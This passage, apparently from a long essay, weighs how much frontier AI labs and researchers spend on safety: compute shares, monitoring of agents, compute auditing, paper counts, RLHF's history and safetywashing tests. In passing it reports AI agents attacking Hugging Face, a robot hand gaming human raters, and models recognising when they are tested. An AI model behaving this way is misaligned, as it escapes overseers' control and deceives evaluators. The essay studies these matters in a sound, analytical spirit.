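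Both the self-interest account and the competition account can explain this. A company that wanted publicity would announce a large number and deliver little. Leaders who feared extinction might make the promise sincerely, then find more urgent uses for every chip as customers multiplied and rivals caught up. In either case, OpenAI benefited from the announcement immediately, but it would have had to set aside the chips later, out of public view.

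### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. This estimate is more informative than a promise because it describes compute the company had already used.

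The 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it leaves out the compute that serves customers. If R&D used two thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used about 4% of the total. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls the estimate conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on processing power. A tenth of a company's researchers could work on safety and use only 2% of its compute if they spent most of their time designing tests and reading results.

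Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. Efforts include staff time and policy work, so the estimate that safety used 6% of R&D compute is consistent with his claim. But the estimate does show that safety work used little of Anthropic's scarcest resource that week.

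A single week can also be unusual. Suppose a company normally uses 1,000 units of R&D compute a week, 60 of them on safety. If a large training run adds 500 units, the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, even though the safety work is unchanged. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a year of them would show whether July was typical.

Journalists have read a second figure in the September post, 12%, in three ways. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says safety work took about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D, and Business Today reports the same. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)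 gives 12% as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would mean it isn't a safety figure. Most of the coverage favours Mint's reading. If that is right, safety's share of compute was about twice as large in AI-driven R&D as in R&D overall, perhaps because checking what agents do takes compute.

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automated monitor examines every action before the agent takes it, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The monitoring makes it harder for an agent to do damage unnoticed. It also lets the company run far more agents than its staff could supervise, so the money spent on it goes toward faster research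 as well as safety.

### Whether following instructions counts as safety

Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest example of work that is both alignment research and product development. After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and often use RLHF as well. The resulting model is better aligned with what its users intend, and is also the product that customers pay for.

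A hypothetical company uses 84 of its 100 units of R&D compute for larger models and better algorithms, 10 for training models to follow instructions, and 6 for studying whether models conceal their goals.

| Rule for counting safety work | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Anything that makes models do what people intend | 16% |
| Instruction training counts half as safety and half as product work | 11% |
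| Only work that does little to improve the product | 6% |

The company could truthfully report any of these numbers if it explained its rule, and the best rule depends on the question. Someone asking how much work might keep AI systems under human direction has a reason to include instruction training, since nobody can direct a model that ignores instructions. But a model that follows instructions can also follow a criminal's, and it can obey whenever someone is checking and still have goals that its developers did not intend.

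Spending on instruction training doesn't show whether the company fears extinction, because a company without that fear would also pay for it to increase sales. The six units on concealed goals are better evidence, although they too could have a commercial purpose if customers worried about deceptive agents.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects regulators to have great difficulty separating the two because companies know much more about their own work. Companies also have a reason to count mixed work as safety research when critics accuse them of neglecting safety. If a law limited capability research, counting it this way would let them do more of it.

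### What monitoring costs OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for it. This 20% is unrelated to the Superalignment pledge, which was a share of a fixed stock of compute.

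How much of OpenAI's compute goes to monitoring therefore depends on how much work the system covers. If it covers a fraction m of everything else the company runs, monitoring takes

0.2m / (1 + 0.2m)

of the total. That is about 2% if the system covers a tenth of the work, 9% if it covers half, and 17% if it covers everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. Coverage is therefore wide, but the 20% applied to the riskiest work, and lighter monitoring elsewhere may cost less.

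This is a real alignment tax, and OpenAI must bear it for as long as the models run. But it is weak evidence that the company's leaders fear extinction, because another break-in could also bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers.

### Moving staff from capability teams

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was reassigning people as well as compute. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams working on pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

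Reassigning these people is a bigger sacrifice than hiring the same number of new safety researchers, because a new hire only adds a salary, while moving a senior pre-training engineer also leaves a gap in the work on the next model. The delay makes the sacrifice somewhat smaller, because a pre-training team has less to do while its next training run is on hold. If the staff return in January, Anthropic will have lent them to safety during a quiet period, but if they stay, it will have accepted a lasting loss to pre-training.

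The announced total combines alignment and security work, but a hundred people on alignment would be much stronger evidence of concern about extinction than a hundred people on security. Amodei wants better protection for model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to make them harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is safety work in the broad sense, because stolen weights could let a careless or hostile group run a dangerous model. But the weights and algorithms are also among Anthropic's most valuable trade secrets, which any company would want to protect.

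Counts of safety staff, like shares of compute, depend on definitions. An engineer who builds the monitor for 30,000 agents might count as a safety researcher, a security engineer or a member of the infrastructure team. A count also needs to be compared with a total, since 100 people are 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but 2% of a staff of 5,000. And it gives a beginner the same weight as a team leader the whole company depends on.

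Companies can also gain from a reputation for this kind of work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, moving staff to safety attracts talented recruits, which makes it less of a sacrifice and so a weaker sign of sincerity. One company's safety spending would also lead others to spend more, as long as candidates are honest about why they chose Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice to fit in, which would mislead rival companies about what attracts people.

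Anthropic is also experimenting with access to its newest models. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody at the company may use that model for research that improves the capabilities of later ones. Staff who work on alignment, safety and security may use it as soon as the company clears it for internal use. This gives them a short head start with the company's best research tool, which would not show up in headcounts or compute shares. The rule works only if Anthropic can distinguish between the two kinds of research.

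### Logging and auditing compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for outsiders to check how companies divide their compute. Their main aim is to verify that a company has slowed its capability research, but the same records would show how much it spends on other things. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need their code and data on record, and if an AI agent started a job, the log identifies the agent.
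2. It converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one hour on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category.
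4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen count ambiguous work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Training a model to follow instructions would count as capability research under this rule. Some of what Anthropic describes as alignment work, such as improving pre-training data, might count too, because Dean and Larsen put generating and filtering data in the capability category. The rule stops companies from relabelling product work as safety, but it also undercounts safety research that improves capabilities.

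One of their invented disclosures shows how much a company's reported safety share depends on how it labels its compute. Capability R&D takes 64% of the company's compute, serving customers 19%, and idle chips 7%. Another 2% both serves customers and produces data for later training. R&D with little effect on capabilities takes 4%, and classifiers that look for misuse by customers take another 4%. This company could say that safety gets 4% of its compute, 8% if the classifiers count, or about 6% of its R&D compute, as in Anthropic's estimate.

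The random sample in the third step is a check on mislabelling that takes little effort. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability category belonged in it, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability research from a description the company wrote.

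Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure would work against a company determined to cheat, which could, for instance, run experiments on compute outside the log or classify capability research as something else. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to evade the rules. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose of distinguishing a company that is slowing down from one that isn't, since in their examples capability research takes 20% of compute at the first and 66% at the second. But the same error would be far too large for judging a safety budget. If a company reported that 6% of its compute went to safety, the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12%.

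An auditor also needs to see the code and data behind the labels. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz says that in practice the evaluators aren't getting all of it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Most of those secrets are in capability research, so companies are most likely to restrict access to the jobs an auditor most needs to examine.

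### Setting a minimum share for safety

AI Futures Project proposes a law that would avoid much of the classification problem by requiring companies to publish. Each frontier developer would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and release the code and results, with limited exceptions, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that used the reserved compute for capability research would have little reason to cheat, because it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor.

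The drawback is that companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published work, and safety research on outdated systems could miss the dangers of new ones. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capability research, and raising it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement works. Anthropic's 6% might not meet even the lower figure, because it is a share of R&D compute and Anthropic may not want to publish all the work behind it.

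In the stricter version, at least 70% of compute would also go to serving customers, which would leave 5% for capability research. AI Futures Project assumes that discoveries from the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Capability research would then effectively get twice the compute that the law appeared to allow.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for internal R&D. An auditor enforcing the cap would not have to separate safety research from capability research. But the cap would limit both, and a company that had to cut research could start with the safety teams.

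## What publications show about the direction of research

Publications are easier to check than a company's account of its own compute because anyone can read them. They also cover thousands of researchers who don't work for frontier developers or for nonprofits funded by worried donors.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model classified each paper as about safety or not, based on its title and abstract. It counted nine safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers. The number rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, and reached 999 in 2026 before that year's NeurIPS. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences, three of them devoted to ethics and society.

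The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks English-language AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Newer ETO figures imply a share just under 3%. *AI safety*, a set of ETO tables for 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with American authors as 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles overall.

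| Papers covered | Years | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| All English-language AI research | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| All English-language AI research | 2019–2024 | Just under 3% (calculated from ETO's figures) |
| Ten conferences | 2020 | 0.5% |
| Ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Three machine-learning conferences | 2025 | 6.1% |
| Two machine-learning conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |

ETO's share is well below the conference figures for 2025 and 2026, but its data stop in 2024. The yearly counts in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* put safety at about 1.9% of the papers at the three machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. ETO's share for those years is higher, which fits its broader definition of safety.

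### How search terms decide the totals

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" as AI safety. This includes work on bias, explainability and resistance to corrupted data. The definition ordinarily excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the field's best-known list of problems, might not qualify. The notable clusters of safety papers in an earlier edition of ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* included ones on data poisoning, gender bias and algorithmic fairness.

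Keyword searches also pick up many irrelevant papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) drew up 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and tested them on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety terms caught 91% of the safety papers, but the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms. The safety list included "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any machine-learning paper. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model check every match, which reduced the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442.

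### How much safety research concerns extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety. They searched two large databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", finishing on 1 November 2023. The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential safety papers. They read through these and kept 383, discarding papers that showed no clear concern for safe AI or applied only to one narrow use.

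Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted 383 papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where systems perform badly on mislabelled or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and includes the papers that discuss extinction directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering tradition of making technology reliable, and that tying it to extinction may drive away potential contributors.

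The ranking partly reflects how the search was done. "Robust" is the usual word for a system that copes with noise, so using it as a search term was bound to bring in many papers on noise. The search also came before most of the recent growth, and it left out most preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review) and forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction often publish. A paper's topic also doesn't reveal its author's motives. But the review shows that a large body of safety research would probably exist without fear of extinction, because unreliable systems are a problem for everyone who uses them.

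More recent conference papers are closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers and alignment training for 20%. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, accounts for 13%, and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, for 12%. Only 48 papers, about 2% of the total, cover the topics most closely tied to fear of a model that works against its developers: scheming and deception, methods for controlling such a model, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Researchers publish much of this work as preprints, reports and blog posts, so conference paper counts understate it.

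### Who writes the papers

The same analysis searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, and the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in 10.

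This pattern fits the field-building account's claim that worried donors mattered most early on, though nine papers are too few to prove much. Most of the growth since then has come from researchers with no visible connection to those donors. The search missed an estimated tenth of the organisational links, far too few to change that conclusion.

Donors may still have indirectly influenced research they didn't fund. A university group that never received a safety grant might build on a method that a funded group invented. It might instead have started studying language models after ChatGPT because other researchers did. Tracing citations from the newer papers back to the funded ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

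### Where money and papers diverge

A dataset published in July 2026 compares the grants for each line of safety work with the number of preprints about it. Interpretability grew from 69 preprints in 2021 to 657 in 2025 but received only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. It has about 37 times as many papers as it would if every grant dollar had produced the same number of papers across the field. Governance, scalable oversight and the mathematical theory of ideal agents have fewer papers than their grants would predict.

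The interpretability gap shrinks or disappears when other funding is counted. The grant figures omit what frontier developers spend on interpretability research from their own budgets. They also omit investment, such as the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised in a single round. Adding that sum to the grants would turn the 37-fold excess of papers into a small shortfall. Interpretability therefore had funding as it grew, but little of the publicly traceable money came from philanthropists.

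The dataset's compiler warns that its list of 323 events, from grants to the founding of organisations, includes only what the compiler managed to record. The search was much more thorough for recent years, so an apparent rise in events may reflect better record-keeping. The compiler also widened the search terms several times, which inflated the counts for individual topics. The word "interpretability" alone brought in so much general machine learning research that removing it cut that topic's count severalfold. The compiler trusts the shape of each curve more than the exact numbers, and considers explanations of why a topic rose or fell open to dispute.

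### The division between safety and ethics research

Roytburg and Miller used their 6,442 papers to measure how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They classed an author as purely safety or purely ethics if all of that person's papers matched only one list of keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If these authors had picked collaborators regardless of field, the figure would have been about 50%.

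The two fields are separate, but less so than the 83.1% figure suggests. About 51% of these authors had work that matched both lists, and Roytburg and Miller's percentages for the two fields fit the overall figure exactly if it leaves out collaborations with those mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, but this is almost entirely because a few prolific people connect everybody in co-authorship networks generally. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

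Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. This is a better sign that the two groups are separate. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are also poorly connected to each other.

Silva found that direct harm to society comes up in 78% of the ethics papers but only 11% of the safety papers. Race comes up in eight of the 2,182 safety papers and is the main subject of none. Silva argues that the field's definition of catastrophe excludes anti-Black racism, even though its effects on Black people are already catastrophic.

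Part of this contrast follows from the method. Silva's language model had to put each paper in exactly one class, and the definition of ethics research included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally count as ethics, however relevant it was to safety. The rise of safety past ethics is more informative, but it doesn't show that safety research displaced ethics research. The ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers could have grown while safety overtook ethics.

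Evidence from companies gives the diversion account more support. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Company papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias had declined until only academics were still studying it. Only 4% of company papers covered high-stakes matters such as medical uses, misinformation and persuasion.

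Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift in research to commercial incentives rather than fear of extinction. A company has little reason to publish proof that its product discriminates, especially when people are already suing AI developers. Alignment research, which Strauss and colleagues define to include RLHF, also improves products. The same shift could therefore have happened at a company whose leaders had never worried about extinction.

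### How RLHF became a product

Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. The lead author was Paul Christiano, and the others included Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. They wanted a way to give an AI system a goal that people could recognise but couldn't write down, such as a good backflip. Their method repeats three steps:

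1. The system tries a task, and a person compares pairs of short video clips of its attempts.
2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that its scores predict the person's choices.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the system to earn higher scores.

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores for two clips, the reward model estimates that

P(the person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

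When a person compares two clips, the one that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The 2017 experiments also showed the method's main weakness, which is that the system can learn to produce what merely looks like success to the person rewarding it. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

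OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. In early 2022 the company described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

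The number of preprints on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. That is a 71-fold increase, compared with about 11-fold for safety preprints as a whole. The totals depend heavily on the search. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) puts "preference alignment", a similar topic, at just over 200 papers a year by 2025. But most of the growth came after ChatGPT, when anyone who wanted to build a competing chatbot had a reason to study RLHF. Classifying those papers as safety research, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did with a widely cited one on following instructions, makes the field look enormously successful, when many of the researchers may only have wanted a better product.

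### Whether RLHF sped up the industry

Critics within the alignment field argue that RLHF, the field's best-known success, shortened the time left to solve harder problems. They say it turned an awkward text generator into something millions of people wanted to use, and the resulting revenue and publicity drew in investors and rivals. Some add that the method hides misalignment, because a model learns to look good to the people rating it.

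Christiano defended work on RLHF in an essay in January 2023. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to AI companies' profits, because a model trained to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle the most obvious faults. He also argued that the more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. Avoiding it, he thought, would have left people underestimating what AI could do, so progress might have been slower at first and then more sudden. He thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder cases, such as supervising a model on tasks that people struggle to judge. He did not claim that all RLHF research was good for safety, and he warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

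The disagreement depends partly on how much RLHF adds to imitation. The InstructGPT comparison supports the critics less than it seems to. The small model that beat one more than a hundred times its size had learned from human-written examples as well as through RLHF, while the large one had received neither kind of training. Later evidence favours Christiano. In 2023 researchers at Meta and several universities trained a model, LIMA, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. In 65% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as those of an OpenAI model that had learned from human feedback. However, LIMA's creators already knew what a successful chatbot sounded like, and they started from a newer model.

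It also matters how soon someone else would have combined the same ideas. Researchers had been training simple agents from human judgements for years before 2017, but nobody knows whether another company would have built a comparable chatbot within months or only after several years. Counting papers can't settle this, because nearly all of them appeared after the product.

A chatbot trained by imitation alone would probably have been worse but still popular, so RLHF seems unlikely to be the main cause of the race that followed. OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT free to the public may have mattered at least as much.

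### Testing for safetywashing

If a method like RLHF improves safety and usefulness together, a better score on a safety test may only mean that the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, offered a way to check in 2024:

1. Collect many models' results on standard tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put them on a common scale.
2. Combine each model's results into a single capability score, c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ, where each z is a test result. The weights w are those that make c capture as much of the variation between models as one number can.
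3. Correlate that score with the models' results on a safety benchmark.

A correlation near 1 means the benchmark ranks models almost exactly as a general ability test would. At 0.9, capability accounts for about 81% of the variation (0.9²), and the other 19% includes measurement error. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many safety benchmarks and also compared them with training compute.

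A low correlation between safety and capability scores isn't enough to make a safety benchmark good, because a test that produced random numbers would also have one. A high correlation can also mislead, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. The two scores would then rise together even if capability alone did nothing for safety. Comparing versions of the same model with and without a particular safety method would show more directly what the method achieved.

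Later studies suggest that the problem is widespread. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and Ren and colleagues had shown that this kind of evidence can be hard to tell apart from general progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a small pilot study of scientific practice in alignment papers. The papers did best at openly stating their limitations, but none had its results independently verified. A larger study of at least 30 papers is planned to test whether this holds more generally.

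Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested, which the correlation test can't detect. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. Its researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. A benchmark could therefore be independent of capability and still fail to predict how such a model behaves with real users.

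### What companies don't publish

The research most relevant to frontier models is often missing from the literature. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, a large public database. It contained no papers from Anthropic, one of the leading safety research groups, because Anthropic publishes on its own website. Strauss and colleagues added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but could not add studies that companies never released, and they note that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves.

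Companies probably withhold more capability research than safety research, because rivals could copy a better training method, while a safety paper improves a company's reputation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

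A company that publishes a larger share of its safety research than of its capability research can look far more devoted to safety than it is. Suppose a company runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes nine of the capability projects and six of the safety ones. Safety would make up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research.

Companies also keep some safety findings private. A company may withhold a method for bypassing its safeguards because criminals could use it, or a study of harm to its users because the users' lawyers could use it as evidence. Outside researchers can rarely tell which reason applied, since companies control the usage records needed to repeat the work.

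## What interviews, field studies and surveys show

Publications show what researchers worked on but rarely why. To learn about their motives and beliefs, social scientists, journalists and members of the field have questioned researchers or studied how their community works.

### How the community recruits and persuades

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), study the people who came to AI safety through effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They call this group an epistemic community, meaning that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four of its activities: online community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

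Ahmed and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. If the student later posts a forecast or an experiment there, it may help persuade the next recruit. Ahmed and colleagues think this explains why the community outlived the FTX Future Fund, which had paid for much of its growth. By then its members worked in companies, universities and policy organisations.

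The summary of a podcast interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, puts the claim more strongly, describing a community sustained by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency", much of it rooted in American fear that China will build AGI first. Wang goes further and says this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. The claim about research is doubtful, because most recent safety papers at leading conferences have no visible link to the community's organisations or funders.

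A loop of this kind doesn't show that the belief is false. Epidemiologists also train students whose findings attract more students. To show that the community sustains its fear regardless of the evidence, one would need cases in which the fear stayed the same despite contrary evidence.

The paper drew little direct response from the alignment community. When someone shared it on a forum popular with alignment researchers, the few comments were about its readability, and one reader couldn't find the main point. But members of the community have made criticisms similar to the paper's.

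Events in November 2026 show how hard it is to separate urgency from evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who used to expect the worst dangers in perhaps a decade now expect them within a few years. The most influential new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The alarm therefore had a cause outside the community's own discussions, but Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so most readers could not judge whether the alarm was justified.

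### Disagreement among safety experts

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what would prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and thought outsiders would underestimate how divided the field was.

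Seven of the experts at least partly accepted the familiar story in which a misaligned AI system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone.

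The experts also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some said it was too insular, with too much abstract theory and too little independent thought, which is similar to what Ahmed and colleagues describe. Some thought the field had fuelled a race by supporting the leading AI companies, which is also the claim in the acceleration account. Others regretted that it had ignored policy for so long or had called for a pause in AI development.

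The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the sample probably exaggerates how evenly the field was split. It also included no one from MIRI, the oldest alignment organisation, which many interviewees criticised. He approached its staff, but none was available. Everyone he interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews are compatible with the study by Ahmed and colleagues. A community can reinforce the belief that AI might end humanity while its members argue about how that would happen and what to do.

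The disagreement matters for funding because fear of extinction alone doesn't determine which research a donor should support. A donor who fears a sudden takeover has a reason to fund research on containing models, while one who fears the slow decay of institutions may get more from funding political scientists.

### What the field gained and lost outside universities

Alignment researchers did much of their early work outside universities, partly because universities didn't want it. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who called for a moratorium, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academics long dismissed the subject as "very fringe". US federal agencies had little interest in funding it, so researchers turned to donors who feared AI.

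Working outside universities made research faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time when new models appear so often. A researcher who expects AGI within two years may not want to spend months on a paper. Nonprofits also have more money than university laboratories and fewer commercial constraints than AI companies. The peer review they avoid is often poor in computer science, where overworked reviewers increasingly delegate reviews to chatbots.

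The field mainly lost criticism from people who don't share its assumptions. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Other researchers have compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They argue that people who are already worried may read too much into a model's behaviour, and that a small set of overlapping authors is unlikely to correct them. They made this criticism because they take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

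Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Grant records support only part of this explanation, because little philanthropic money went specifically to interpretability. Anthropic's example and students' ability to do the work without a frontier developer's computers may have mattered more than grants.

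Close personal ties also create conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano helped to invent RLHF at OpenAI, founded the organisation in which METR began, and now sits on OpenAI's board. He is married to Ajeya Cotra, who advised Coefficient Giving on AI and now works at METR, one of the two groups that OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Transformer's sources say that people generally handle such conflicts in good faith. But outsiders have to take that on trust, which is harder when the field has also given up the formal checks that other sciences use.

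Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. That gives it a reason to treat the field's donors favorably, so its criticism of them is more credible than its praise would be.

In the same article, a former OpenAI employee recalls policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there says the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. These accounts fit poorly with the view that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products, at least when applied to what OpenAI let its researchers publish. Both sources are anonymous, and executives may still have found it useful to issue warnings themselves.

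### What AI researchers believe about extinction

Most AI researchers don't belong to this community. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest record of their views, having surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. It isn't a neutral pollster, since its blog includes a post called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its latest survey, conducted in December 2024.

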